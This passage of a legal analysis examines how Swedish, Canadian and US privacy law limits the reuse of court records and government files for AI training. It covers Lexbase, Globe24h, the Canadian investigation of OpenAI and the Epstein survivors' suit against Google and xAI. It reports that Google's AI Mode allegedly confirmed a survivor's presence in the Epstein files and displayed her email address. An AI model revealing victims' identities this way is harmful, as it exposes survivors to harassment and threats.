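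The last question was whether selling unedited convictions can count as journalism. In 2008, in a case about the Finnish company that published tax data, the CJEU defined journalism as disclosing information to the public by any medium. In 2025, the Swedish Supreme Court read that case to mean that even selling unaltered official records might qualify. The new ruling narrows the definition considerably. A publisher must edit or adapt the material, or at least choose what to publish under an editorial policy. It must also check the facts and follow the profession's ethical rules. A publisher can still qualify if it charges money, publishes online or writes about crime.

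Reporters may also rely on the exemption when they gather and sort personal data for a story, including material they end up not using. But a database of judgments would qualify only if it were intended exclusively for journalism, so being useful to journalists is not enough. Lexbase seemed to be open to anyone who paid.

The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the facts to the national court, so the Attunda judges must check whether Lexbase edits its material or has an editorial policy, whether journalists' ethical rules bind it, and whether anyone can buy access. They must also decide what, if anything, ND receives. Eriksson (2026) reported in *Efter förhandsavgörandet* that the parties returned to court in October 2026. The losing side may still appeal. The law firm Lindahl concludes in *The CJEU Sets Limits on Sweden's Ability to Restrict the Application* that a certificate alone will no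 longer prevent the GDPR from applying.

The Swedish privacy regulator acted on that view in November 2026, when it reprimanded Lexbase and three other search services, Krimfup, MrKoll and Upplysning, and stated that they must follow the GDPR despite their certificates (Karpmyr (2026), in *IMY*). A reprimand is a formal finding without a fine, which is a mild sanction for companies whose business is selling this information.

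Authorities may now also become more cautious. In October an administrative court of appeal cited the Lexbase ruling when it refused to give a news agency documents from the Swedish Prosecution Authority (Kindbom 2026, *Nyhetsbyrå nekas få ut handlingar*). The court apparently did not regard AI-generated articles about criminal cases as journalism. If other courts agree, a company that automates its reporting will find it harder to get the records than Siren did.

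The CJEU has also limited bulk access to less sensitive records. Latvia put the details of all shareholders in public limited companies online, including their identity numbers, and anyone could download them in bulk without identifying themselves. Seventeen minority shareholders objected, partly because nobody can restrict how people use the data afterwards. In September 2026 the court held that the GDPR prohibits such disclosure when there are no conditions on access, such as showing a legitimate interest (CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026)).

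### A request for training data

Neither the Swedish Supreme Court nor the CJEU considered AI training in these cases, so applying them to a developer is inference. Suppose a company with no news business asks a Swedish court for ten years of criminal judgments to train a chatbot. The size of the request would be enough for the court to consider section 7. Splitting it into smaller requests might not help, because the Supreme Court also counted repeated requests against Siren and Trobar. Article 10 would apply more clearly to a private company that wants thousands of convictions for a commercial product than to a news agency. Siren and Trobar obtained their documents because they did at least some journalism. The developer would have no similar interest to rely on, so the court would probably refuse.

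The developer could ask for the judgments without the personal data, since section 7 makes that data secret. This would often be good enough for training a language model, because the legal reasoning would remain. But someone would have to edit thousands of judgments, and deleting names may not hide the identity of a victim whose case was in the local newspaper.

A company that already holds judgments under Siren's conditions is in a different position, because those conditions do not mention training. The Supreme Court removed the clause that would most clearly have ruled out a general chatbot. Siren could apparently train a model to pick out newsworthy judgments for its own editors, because no customer would see the documents. It would also have a good argument that this is preparation for publishing, which the journalism exemption covers.

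Letting customers use the model would be riskier. If a customer types in a name and the model returns that person's conviction, the customer has received personal data from the judgments, and the words "in whatever form" seem broad enough to cover that. The model would also work much like the search function that the conditions prohibit. Siren would have to show that the model cannot reveal a named person's conviction, or filter its answers reliably. Even then, a general chatbot is not journalism under the CJEU's definition, so the GDPR would apply in full. Without a law that authorises training on convictions, Article 10 would be a bigger obstacle than the conditions.

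Civil judgments might be easier to get. Under the reasoning in Qura's case, a court should presume that the recipient will follow the GDPR unless it has a particular reason to doubt this. A developer's announced plan to train on unedited medical evidence might give the court such a reason. Even if the court released the text, the developer would need an exception under Article 9 for the health data.

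A developer could buy judgments from a commercial database instead of getting them from the courts. This has become less attractive because the French regulator's check for manifestly unlawful datasets is harder to pass when the Swedish regulator has reprimanded the seller.

Conditions can also take effect after judgments have been distributed. Roaring, which resells legal data, told customers in *Legal documents with confidentiality restrictions* that some judgments in its service had become subject to restrictions after the Supreme Court's decisions. Courts had imposed the restrictions earlier, but they were still under review, and some of the judgments had been available since spring 2024. Roaring and its supplier could change what the service delivered from then on, but not any model a customer had already trained on the judgments.

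## Court decisions and AI training under Canadian privacy law

Canadian courts publish most of their decisions online, whereas Swedish courts consider who is asking before they release criminal judgments in bulk. Canadian privacy law then limits what companies may do with the personal information in those decisions. The main federal statute, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), requires organisations that handle personal information in the course of commercial activity to get each person's consent unless an exception applies. PIPEDA has no general equivalent of legitimate interest, the legal basis that European developers usually rely on, so a company that wants to train on thousands of decisions will look for an exception.

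The most promising exception to the consent requirement covers publicly available information, but only the kinds listed in the Government of Canada's *Regulations Specifying Publicly Available Information* (2000): telephone directories, professional directories, statutory registries, court and tribunal records, and publications such as newspapers. A company may use the personal information in court records without consent only if its collection, use and disclosure "relate directly to the purpose for which the information appears in the record".

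Canada has therefore written purpose limitation into its definition of a public court record. Under the regulation, a use must relate directly to the purpose of the record, no matter who holds the copy, so a company that scrapes a court's website cannot substitute its own purpose, as it can under the UK's 2025 act. This test is also stricter than the European rule, which prohibits uses that are incompatible with the original purpose. For example, printing a judgment in a language textbook as a sample of formal English may be compatible with the purpose of open courts, but it hardly relates directly to it.

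PIPEDA adds a second test in subsection 5(3). An organisation may handle personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even if the information is exempt from the consent requirement.

### One decision on two websites

In 2015 a woman discovered a court decision about her in a company's online legal database. It contained intimate details about her and her family, and she told the federal privacy commissioner that knowing subscribers could read them was traumatic. She complained that the company had never asked for her consent, had ignored a publication ban and had let search engines index the decision. The commissioner's office found no ban and no indexing, and concluded that the company did not need her consent (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Online legal database doesn't need consent to use publicly available court decisions*,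 2015). It reasoned that the company supported the open-court principle by making decisions more readily available to lawyers and academics, so its purpose related directly to the courts' own reason for publishing.

The office did not count the company's access fees against it. The woman learned when and where the company had obtained the decision, but not who had read it, because the company was entitled to protect its subscribers' confidentiality.

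Her decision did appear in search results, but through another company's website, almost certainly Globe24h, which Sebastian Radulescu ran from Constanța, Romania. In 2013 he began republishing Canadian decisions taken from court websites and from CanLII, a free database of Canadian law. CanLII had noticed bulk downloads in late 2012 and blocked every customer of the internet provider they came from.

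Unlike CanLII and most courts, Radulescu let search engines index the decisions, so a search for someone's name could turn up their divorce, bankruptcy or immigration case. The first result for one woman's name was a decision that described her as a sex worker, in a case where she had only been a witness. Radulescu offered to remove personal information within 72 hours for 19 euros. Free removal could take 180 days, and later required a letter to Romania with proof of identity. One complainant paid 200 euros to have a decision taken down, then found that removing other rulings on the same matter would cost her 200 euros each.

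The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Website that generates revenue by republishing Canadian court decisions* (2015) explains why republishing the decisions did not relate directly to the courts' purpose. It relies on a model policy that a committee of the Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, posted in 2005. The policy says the public should have access to every judgment, but courts should stop search engines from indexing them so that people don't find judgments when they are not looking for court records. Most Canadian courts follow this advice. Canada therefore has a more concrete explanation for putting judgments online than Britain has for its employment register. The judgments are there for people who want to consult precedents or check on judges, and the courts try to keep them out of the search results of people looking up a neighbour.

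Radulescu reasonably asked why courts put their decisions online if they did not want everyone to see them. He noted that Romania anonymises the case law on its courts' portal, and argued that Canada should do the same instead of limiting redistribution. Anonymising would protect people better than instructing crawlers to stay away, because crawler operators can ignore the instruction. But a court's decision to leave names in does not mean that every use of those names serves the court's purpose.

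In June 2014, a Calgary man whom the court calls A.T. found through Google that Globe24h, a Romanian website, had republished a labour board decision about his dispute with a former employer. He believed this had cost him at least one job offer. In *A.T. v Globe24h.com* (2017), Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled for him. The court held that PIPEDA applied to the site because the decisions, most of the visitors and the harm were Canadian. It found that the site was not journalism, since it added no commentary or analysis, and that its main purpose was to get people to pay to have decisions removed, which a reasonable person would not consider appropriate.

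The judge also held that the site's purposes did not relate directly to the purpose of the decisions. They were "unrelated to the open courts principle", and the site undermined the justice system, because people may avoid going to court if anyone can find their case by searching for their name.

The judge ordered Radulescu to remove all Canadian decisions containing personal information, have them removed from search engine caches, and stop republishing them unlawfully. He awarded A.T. $5,000 in damages and $300 in costs. Because Radulescu had no known assets in Canada, the most useful part of the judgment was probably the declaration that he had broken the law, which A.T. and others could send to Google with a request to remove the links.

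The ruling is a weaker precedent than it looks because Radulescu did not take part, so nobody argued his side, and because he profited from people's distress in a way that few legal publishers would. A free site that let search engines index decisions and did not charge for removal would have a better case. However, the commissioner's office thought that exposing the decisions to search engines would be an inappropriate purpose even without the fees. The commissioner has since asked the Federal Court to order Google to remove specific results, according to Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over 'right to be forgotten' case* (2026).

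### Clearview AI and freedom of expression

Radulescu never argued in court that Canadian privacy law restricted his freedom of expression, but Clearview AI did, in Alberta. The American company had scraped billions of images from public websites, including pictures of Albertans, to build a facial recognition tool that it marketed to the police. Alberta's privacy commissioner found that this broke the province's privacy act, which covers most private organisations there, and ordered the company to take corrective steps.

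The law firm Torys (2025) reports that Alberta's Court of King's Bench dismissed Clearview's application to quash the order in May 2025. The commissioner had read "publicly available" narrowly, so that information does not qualify merely because it is on an open web page. The court found this reading of the act reasonable, according to Samra and Talha.

But the court also held that sections 12, 17 and 20 of the act, read that way, unjustifiably infringed freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) reports. Search engines also copy personal information without consent, so a general consent requirement would make much of their ordinary work unlawful. The judge therefore widened the exemption for publications by removing its examples of magazines, books and newspapers. This did not help Clearview, because its purpose was still unreasonable.

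The law firm BLG (2025) read the decision as favourable to companies that scrape the web to train AI. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, called it a partial victory for the commissioner and also considered it relevant to generative AI. BLG's reading is plausible for general web text, at least in Alberta. It applies poorly to court decisions, because the court was thinking of people who post about themselves without using privacy settings. A.T. did not post his labour board decision, and the board had not meant it to come up in a Google search.

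A developer could make a different constitutional argument for using court decisions. The Supreme Court of Canada has long treated open courts as part of freedom of expression, so limiting the reuse of judgments arguably restricts more important speech than limiting the reuse of personal photographs. But the court also accepted in *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021) that protecting people's dignity can justify limits on openness when the information is sensitive enough. A rule that lets anyone read a decision and restricts only how companies use the personal information in it is a fairly light limit. The Alberta ruling did not affect the federal condition on court records.

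### The findings on OpenAI

The federal privacy commissioner began investigating OpenAI in April 2023 after a complaint, and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined in May. The four regulators published *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) on 6 May 2026. It covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT when the investigation started. OpenAI did not let the investigators examine its systems, so they relied heavily on the company's own account, along with staff interviews and their own tests of ChatGPT.

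By that account, more than 99 per cent of the text for the models' initial training came from publicly accessible websites, and OpenAI licensed the rest. The regulators mention forum posts, product reviews, social media, articles and books. They do not name court decisions as a source, although they cite *Globe24h* on jurisdiction over foreign companies and on the meaning of journalism. But some Canadian decisions may have reached the models through Common Crawl, an archive of web pages going back to 2008 that OpenAI used. Most Canadian court websites instruct crawlers to stay out, but Globe24h allowed crawling, so a crawler that followed the courts' instructions could still have collected the same decisions from Globe24h in Romania.

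All four regulators accepted that developing and running ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose. They also accepted that using some of its users' conversations to improve the models was proportionate, because OpenAI had separated them from user accounts and filtered out some identifiers. However, they found OpenAI's collection of web text overbroad despite its appropriate purpose. OpenAI had excluded only a few categories of website, and had not screened out social media, sites aimed at children or sites with information about vulnerable groups. The text inevitably included medical details, political opinions and information about children, some of it posted by people other than those it described.

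OpenAI called the personal information incidental. It said that the text was not organised by person, that converting it into tokens made the processing less intrusive, and that models have to learn how personal details fit into sentences. It also argued that complete anonymisation was technically impossible without damaging the models. The Quebec regulator accepted that models have to learn how personal details fit into sentences, and all four regulators accepted that a large and varied body of text may make ChatGPT more useful. But they rejected OpenAI's claim that it had no less intrusive way to train the models, because during the investigation the company had developed a tool that detects and masks identifying details about private individuals before training.

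This argument relies partly on hindsight. A tool that existed by 2026 does not prove OpenAI could have built it in time for GPT-3.5, and the regulators conceded the company may have faced technical hurdles. The argument would be stronger against someone who trained on raw court decisions, because courts replaced names with initials long before language models existed, as Justice Mosley did for A.T.

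OpenAI mainly argued that people had implicitly consented by leaving information on the open web. Under guidelines from the federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators, a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, if the use falls outside people's reasonable expectations, or if it leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm. The three regulators held that implied consent was not enough for the web text on the first two grounds. Someone who reviewed a product in 2015 could not have expected to help train a chatbot, and many people did not know that others had written about them.

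OpenAI cited the Clearview ruling to argue that people expect less privacy for what they post openly. The regulators answered that these expectations are lower but still exist. They added that people know what search engines do, whereas ChatGPT was new when OpenAI trained the models at issue.

OpenAI did not claim the exemption for publicly available information for its web text, but the regulators considered it anyway. They distinguished information that is "publicly available" under the regulations from information that is merely accessible. Social media posts do not qualify. They added that the exemption would generally not apply because OpenAI's purpose was unrelated to people's purpose in posting the information. OpenAI thought the exemption might cover some licensed news articles, but these made up a tiny share of the data. The regulators' reasoning about purpose would also weigh against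 applying the exemption to court decisions used to train a general chatbot, since the federal regulation makes the exemption for those records depend on purpose.

In Quebec, OpenAI also relied on an exception for journalistic, historical and genealogical material. The regulator agreed that some of the data, such as licensed news, might qualify, but it refused to treat ChatGPT's training as journalism. It used the three criteria that the *Globe24h* court had adopted: journalism informs a community about issues it values, involves original production, and makes a disciplined effort to be accurate and fair.

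### Four regulators and three outcomes

The regulators agreed on most of the facts but not on whether OpenAI had fixed the problems. The federal commissioner found the complaint justified and conditionally resolved, meaning the office accepted OpenAI's changes provided the company keeps its promises. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and used the masking tool throughout development of its current models. In OpenAI's own tests, the tool found 98 to 99 per cent of the personal information in a benchmark. OpenAI also promised clearer notices, tighter rules on keeping old datasets and quarterly progress reports.

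The federal office accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent for future models if it has "significantly and meaningfully mitigated" the risk to privacy. The office reasoned partly that the public now knows much more about how companies train AI, so people are more likely to expect it. This reasoning is uncomfortable because a company can change what people expect by doing something often enough to become known for it, and people who know about a practice have not necessarily agreed to it.

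The British Columbia and Alberta regulators considered the consent problem unresolved because their provinces' statutes do not let them infer consent from changed expectations and better safeguards. Apart from special rules for insurance and similar plans, consent without express agreement requires that the person either volunteered the information to the company for the purpose in question or received a notice and a reasonable chance to refuse. OpenAI had met neither condition for the web text, and the two regulators found that the company "has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent" for that text. They drew no conclusion about later models.

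Quebec's regulator considered the problems with purposes, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved, but not those with consent and retention. It wanted OpenAI to check whether people had learned, when they first gave their information, that it would become public and that others might train AI on it. It also found that OpenAI should not have used people's ChatGPT conversations for training by default.

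The regulators originally recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models on information it had collected without consent, or show why it could not. OpenAI replied that untraining was not currently feasible. The federal office was satisfied that retiring the two models had ended the overbroad use.

The federal position could let a developer avoid the condition on court records. If masking and public awareness are enough for implied consent, the developer might never need to show that training relates directly to open courts. But the federal office assumed that the personal information left after masking would be a small part of a huge web dataset. In a collection of family, immigration and bankruptcy decisions, nearly every document is about someone's private troubles, and many of these people would be recognisable even without their names. Suing for custody of one's children also doesn't imply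 consent to AI training.

### CanLII and Caseway

For many developers, CanLII's terms of use are a bigger practical obstacle than PIPEDA. In November 2024, CanLII sued Caseway, a Canadian company with an AI legal research tool, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. It accused Caseway of copying decisions in bulk from CanLII's website, in breach of its terms of use and copyright. The parties later settled, so the court did not rule on whether a developer may train on the collection.

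Even a full trial might not have addressed the privacy question, because CanLII was protecting its investment in the collection and the people named in the decisions were not parties. Copyright would also have been an uncertain basis for its claim. In *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a publisher can own copyright in its headnotes and edited reports of cases, but not in the judges' reasons on their own. The terms of use are probably a stronger basis, since they apply to bulk downloading whether or not anyone owns the text.

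CanLII's terms of use bind only people who use CanLII. A developer who collects decisions from the courts' own websites must comply with any terms those sites set, and with PIPEDA.

### Does training relate directly to open courts?

If a company trained a model on Canadian decisions and sold it to lawyers as a research tool, its best precedent would be the 2015 database case. The commissioner's office accepted a commercial product containing sensitive decisions because it made the law easier for professionals to find. A model that can explain how judges treat unfair dismissal serves the same purpose, and it might help people without lawyers even more, since they struggle most with a database. The Canadian Judicial Council's policy also favours using new technology to support open courts. On this view, training is just a step in building the tool, like indexing a database to make it searchable.

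The opposing argument starts from the word "directly". A database subscriber reads the decision itself and can assess the judge. A trained model produces new sentences, which may be wrong and which a reader often cannot trace to any decision. Training helps make a product that may help someone understand the law, but publishing the decision does so more directly. The comparison with an index is also imperfect, because an index sends the reader back to the text.

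The regulation also applies to personal information, not to the decision as a whole. A legal model needs the judge's reasoning about notice periods. The claimant's diagnosis and her children's ages usually add nothing to that reasoning, so it is hard to argue that training on them relates directly to explaining the law. The company could answer that the commissioner's office did not divide up the decision in this way for the database, and that a legal research tool should recognize names like *Juman v. Doucette* because lawyers cite cases by the parties' names. But the tool can use retrieval to fetch the decision and its citation without holding every litigant's details in its weights, which weakens this answer.

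The most important factor is whether users can ask about particular people. In *Globe24h*, court decisions appeared when someone searched for a person's name without looking for court records. A public chatbot that told an employer about an applicant's labour dispute would do the same harm, even if it never quoted the decision. A tool for lawyers that refuses such questions is much closer to the 2015 database, where the office found no sign that outsiders could access the decisions.

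Training can probably relate directly to open courts if the developer builds a legal research tool, removes details about the parties that the law does not depend on, and links the answers to the decisions. The argument is much weaker if the developer trains on the raw text, because it is then using personal information it does not need. Training on the raw text would also risk failing the appropriate purposes test, since OpenAI collected too much even though all four regulators accepted its purpose. A developer that trains a general chatbot on judgments for their well-edited prose has almost no case.

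The regulation requires the collection, use and disclosure of the information to relate directly to the purpose of the record. The disclosure requirement is a further problem for a developer that releases its model for anyone to download. If the weights have memorized passages about litigants, the developer discloses those passages to everyone who downloads the model, including people with no interest in the courts, and it can no longer block questions about named people.

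## The Epstein files and American law on public records

The United States has no general rule like Canada's condition on court records, which applies to any company that uses them commercially. Federal statutes limit the use of a few kinds of records, and the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press makes it hard to punish anyone for using what the government has already made public. Both bear on a lawsuit over the Epstein files, government records whose release exposed crime victims' names and contact details. The defendants include two AI companies.

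### Three million pages

Jeffrey Epstein was a financier and convicted sex offender who abused girls and young women for decades. He died in federal custody in August 2019 while awaiting trial on sex-trafficking charges. In November 2025 Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act almost unanimously. It requires the attorney general to publish nearly all the Justice Department's unclassified records about him within 30 days, in a searchable and downloadable database. In *Phang v. Blanche* (2026), a case about files the department held back, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the act "an unprecedented disclosure law". The act lets the department withhold victims' personal information, but sets no conditions on how people use the published files.

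Some of the records came from discovery in the prosecution of Ghislaine Maxwell, Epstein's associate, and a protective order restricted their use. On 9 December 2025 Judge Paul Engelmayer of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) changed the order so that the Justice Department could publish them, and added a mechanism to protect victims from accidental disclosure. Congress had in effect given the documents a new purpose, and anyone could now download papers that the lawyers in one criminal case had received in confidence.

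The department published the files between 19 December and 30 January. On the last day Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told Congress that the release exceeded three million pages, and that his staff had "erred on the side of over-collecting". CP24 (2026), a Canadian news channel, reported that survivors' lawyers found thousands of redaction errors and asked the department to take down millions of documents. The department blamed human and technical errors. On 3 February a federal judge in Manhattan announced that the survivors had resolved their privacy complaints, as Brush (2026) reported in *Feds Vow New Effort To Protect Privacy Of Epstein's Victims*. Two days later officials told the court they had withdrawn at least 9,500 documents.

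The fullest account of the redaction failures comes from the survivors' lawyers, in Erickson Kramer Osborne's *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Damages* (2026). No court has tested their claims. The lawyers allege that reviewers drew black boxes over names without deleting the text underneath, so anyone could recover it by copying and pasting. They also allege that reviewers left names in the files' metadata, blacked out a detail in one document that was visible in another, and never checked whole batches of foreign-language files.

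If the allegation about the black boxes is right, it matters particularly for AI. A person looking at the page sees only a black box, but software that prepares PDF files for a training set usually extracts the text stored in the file. It would collect the name with the rest of the text, and the developer might never know.

### The suit against the government, Google and xAI

On 26 March 2026 a Californian survivor, Jane Doe 1, sued the United States and Google in the federal court for Northern California (case 5:26-cv-02624). She wants to represent about 100 survivors whom she says the department identified. Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data* (2026) lists names, phone numbers, e-mail addresses, occupations and photographs among the details at issue. On 8 June four more survivors joined the suit and added xAI, the company behind the chatbot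 Grok, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry *Jane Doe 1 v. United States of America*.

The claim against the government rests on the Privacy Act of 1974, which, with some exceptions, bars federal agencies from disclosing certain records about a person without her written consent. To win damages, the survivors must show that the department acted intentionally or wilfully. Their lawyers argue that it chose to release many files quickly, knowing that its review system would miss names. They also suggest that officials were retaliating against survivors who had campaigned for the release. The evidence for retaliation is weaker and consists largely of the department's failure to pursue copies on other websites.

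The claim against Google concerns AI Mode, a version of its search engine that writes out answers. Jane Doe 1's lawyers typed in her name and asked whether it appeared in the released files. By their account, AI Mode confirmed that it did, described her as the sender of several e-mails, and displayed her full e-mail address as a link for writing to her. They say they had notified Google of the pages several times in February and March, giving their URLs, and that such answers continued for weeks after her first request. Strangers have phoned, e-mailed and threatened survivors, and accused them of conspiring with Epstein. Because the lawyers supplied her name, their example does not show that AI Mode would identify victims to someone who asked only about Epstein, but a suspicious employer or a stalker would also start with a name.

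All three defendants asked the court to dismiss the case in August. Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional* reports that they argued the disclosure was not wilful. This argument directly answers the Privacy Act claim, but it helps Google and xAI much less, because they face claims under California law for unfair competition, invasion of privacy, negligence and negligent infliction of emotional distress.

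The companies' more obvious protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Gizmodo mentioned when the suit began. It generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, such as a list of search results. But AI Mode writes new sentences, and the survivors' lawyers deliberately called its answers "Google-created content". American courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers text that a model composes from other people's pages.

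Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi handled the early disputes. On 28 September she paused discovery against the companies because she could decide their motion from the complaint alone. She let discovery continue against the government, whose motion depended more on facts that only the government had. Because the survivors filed a new complaint on 13 November, she denied the companies' motion as moot, leaving them free to file another.

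On 26 November IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed* (2026) reported that a federal judge had let the Privacy Act claim against the department go ahead. At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support the claim, so nobody has yet found that the department acted wilfully. The claims against Google and xAI remained undecided.

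### Harm from retrieval and harm from training

The survivors' example from AI Mode involves retrieval. As their lawyers describe it, the tool splits a question into smaller ones, runs many searches at once and writes a single answer from the results. The answer about Jane Doe 1 referred to Jmail, a website for searching Epstein's e-mails. The harm therefore depends on copies that a search engine can find when someone asks, and AI Mode could not retrieve them if they all disappeared.

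The method for removing the copies is well known, but it is slow because each holder must act separately. The department can take down its file, Jmail can delete an e-mail, and Google can drop a page from its index and cache. A survivor only has to give the address of the page. The department's withdrawal did not remove copies that other people had already made.

Suppose a developer downloaded the database in January 2026 and trained a model on it that spring. If the department later withdraws a file, deleting it from the training set affects only models trained afterwards, as with a withdrawn judgment. If the company launches the existing model that autumn, it might still connect a woman's name with Epstein, even for users who have web search switched off, long after the department withdrew the file.

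Models mostly memorize repeated text, so a woman who wrote hundreds of e-mails that several websites copied is more exposed than one whose address appears once. A model might also learn to connect her name with Epstein's without learning why, and then describe her as his associate when she was a victim. That would support an accusation that strangers already make against survivors. A retrieval tool can make the same mistake, but it can also link to the document so that readers can check.

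The developer could retrain the model without the files, which is expensive, or filter its answers. But a filter that looks for particular names needs a list of them, and few survivors would want AI companies to hold a list of Epstein's victims. A company could avoid the list by having its model refuse to link any private individual to Epstein. The survivors' lawyers report that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity gave no victim information in similar tests. Those products may have had such a rule, or their searches may have missed the files, so tests like these cannot show whether a model learned the names in training.

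Harm from training is therefore a possibility in this case, while the survivors say that retrieval has harmed them. A court could order Google to stop displaying their details without ruling on training.

### Publishing what the government has revealed

The companies have a possible defence under the First Amendment as well as Section 230. In *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), a Georgia television station broadcast the name of a 17-year-old who had been raped and had died. Its reporter had found the name in the indictments, which a court clerk showed him. State law made it a crime to publish a rape victim's name, and the girl's father sued for invasion of privacy. The Supreme Court held that a state may not penalise the accurate publication of a name from court records that are open to the public. A state that wants to protect privacy in its court proceedings has to keep the private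 details out of the public documents.

*Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989) resembles the Epstein case more closely, because the government had made a mistake. A woman told the Jacksonville sheriff's department that she had been robbed and sexually assaulted, and the department left a report with her full name in its press room. A trainee reporter copied it, and a weekly newspaper printed her name, against its own policy. A man then phoned her mother and threatened to rape her again. She moved house, changed her phone number and sought counselling. The sheriff's department settled with her for $2,500, and a jury awarded her $100,000 against the newspaper.

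The Supreme Court overturned the award. When a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, a state can punish publication only to serve an interest "of the highest order". The justices gave three reasons why Florida's law failed. The government could have protected the woman by controlling its own records. The law imposed liability whether or not the disclosure was offensive. It also applied only to the mass media, so a neighbour who spread the name maliciously would have escaped liability.

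Google could argue that, like the newspaper, it repeated accurate information that officials had released in error. In 2004 the California Supreme Court similarly refused to hold a documentary maker liable for facts taken from public court records. The survivors can point out that the Florida newspaper published once, before anyone complained, whereas Google had received their complaints and the department had withdrawn documents and acknowledged that it should have redacted them. A clickable link to a victim's e-mail address also adds very little to public debate. But the court in *Florida Star* considered whether the article's subject was important, not whether the victim's name was, and the importance of the Epstein investigation is hard to dispute. The survivors' claim is stronger if it covers only the contact details and only the period after Google received notice.

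Both cases concern penalties for publishing true information, and a developer who only trains a model on a record has not yet published it. Neither case involved training, and neither holds that people may use public records however they like.

### Getting the records in the first place

The same court has been much less generous to people who want the government to hand over records. *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978) arose from the trial of President Nixon's aides over the Watergate cover-up, where prosecutors played about 22 hours of White House recordings. Reporters received transcripts, but broadcasters wanted copies of the tapes to air and sell. The Supreme Court accepted that the public has a general right to inspect and copy court records, but said judges may refuse to let their files become "a vehicle for improper purposes" such as private spite, scandal or harm to a business's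 competitive position. Congress had passed a separate law for releasing Nixon's recordings, so the court left the release of the tapes to that process.

*Nixon* lets an American judge consider why someone wants to copy a court's records, much as *Cape* does in England. A judge could reasonably refuse a request for ten thousand divorce files to use as training text. *Nixon* has little effect on documents that a court has already put online.

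The Supreme Court dealt with bulk compilation in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). The FBI held rap sheets, or criminal history summaries, on more than 24 million people. Journalists requested one under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on access to government records. They argued that releasing it would not invade anyone's privacy, because most of the entries were already public in courthouses or police stations. The court disagreed. It held that people keep significant privacy when finding the facts about them would take a diligent search of many archives, and that a single computerised summary removes that protection. It also held that the act exists to show citizens what their government is doing, and that a private person's rap sheet shows very little of that.

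This is close to a purpose limit, and it addresses the harm of scale that troubled Adams about the British employment register. It also fits language models fairly well, since a model trained on scattered records might answer a question that once took a week of travelling between courthouses. But *Reporters Committee* lets an agency withhold records without giving it any control over those it releases. The requester's purpose is generally irrelevant under the act, so an agency cannot ask, as a Swedish court can, what the recipient will do with the data. In 2004 the Supreme Court added that information released under the act belongs to the public and that the act has no mechanism for limiting its spread.

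Legislators can, however, limit access to public records by purpose. California once gave out arrested people's addresses only to those who declared a scholarly, journalistic, political, governmental or investigative purpose and promised not to use the addresses to sell anything. A company that sold the addresses to lawyers and driving schools sued. In *Los Angeles Police Department v. United Reporting* (1999), the Supreme Court rejected its broad challenge, treating the law as a condition on getting information that California did not have to release at all.

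### Statutes that limit purposes

The Privacy Act grew out of the 1973 report that proposed fair information practices, and it contains a form of purpose limitation. An agency can disclose a record without consent for a "routine use", which the agency must announce in advance and which must be compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record. The European compatibility test has a similar structure, but it applies to companies as well as governments.

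Officials who share data inside the government can still face lawsuits under the act. In March 2026 Judge Christopher Cooper allowed federal employees to pursue a claim that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had violated the act by accessing their personal information (Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit By Fed Workers Allowed to Move Forward* (2026)). The digital rights group EFF, which represents two unions in a similar case, says the act "tightly limits" the government's use of personal information.

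The Privacy Act has two serious weaknesses for the Epstein survivors. It binds only agencies, so it gives survivors no claim against Google, xAI or a developer who trains on the files. Its damages also do not cover emotional distress, as the Supreme Court held in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), where a pilot had sued after agencies shared the fact that he had HIV. A survivor may recover lost income or the cost of changing her phone number, but not compensation for fear or humiliation, even if she proves that the Justice Department acted wilfully.

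The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 goes further because it binds the people who receive the data. Congress passed it after a stalker killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, whose home address a private investigator had obtained from California's motor vehicle department. The act prohibits state motor vehicle departments from releasing personal information except for a list of permitted uses. Anyone who knowingly obtains, discloses or uses that information for a purpose not on the list can owe the driver at least $2,500.

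In *Maracich v. Spears* (2013), lawyers in South Carolina suspected that car dealers were charging buyers an illegal fee. They obtained buyers' names and addresses from the state and wrote to more than 34,000 people, partly to find clients. They relied on the permitted use for litigation, which covers investigation before a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that this use does not cover letters whose predominant purpose is to solicit clients. The majority read the exceptions narrowly because a broad reading of "in connection with" litigation would have let lawyers use almost anyone's data. The dissenters thought that gathering plaintiffs for an existing suit was an ordinary part of litigation.

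A developer who wanted to train a general chatbot on driver records would face the same difficulty. The act does not list training among its permitted uses. The closest is research and statistical reports, provided that nobody publishes or rediscloses the personal information or uses it to contact people. That exception might let an insurer's researchers train a model on accident patterns, but it would not cover a chatbot that could recite a driver's address. The act therefore treats training differently depending on whether the model retains personal details, roughly as the European exception for statistics does.

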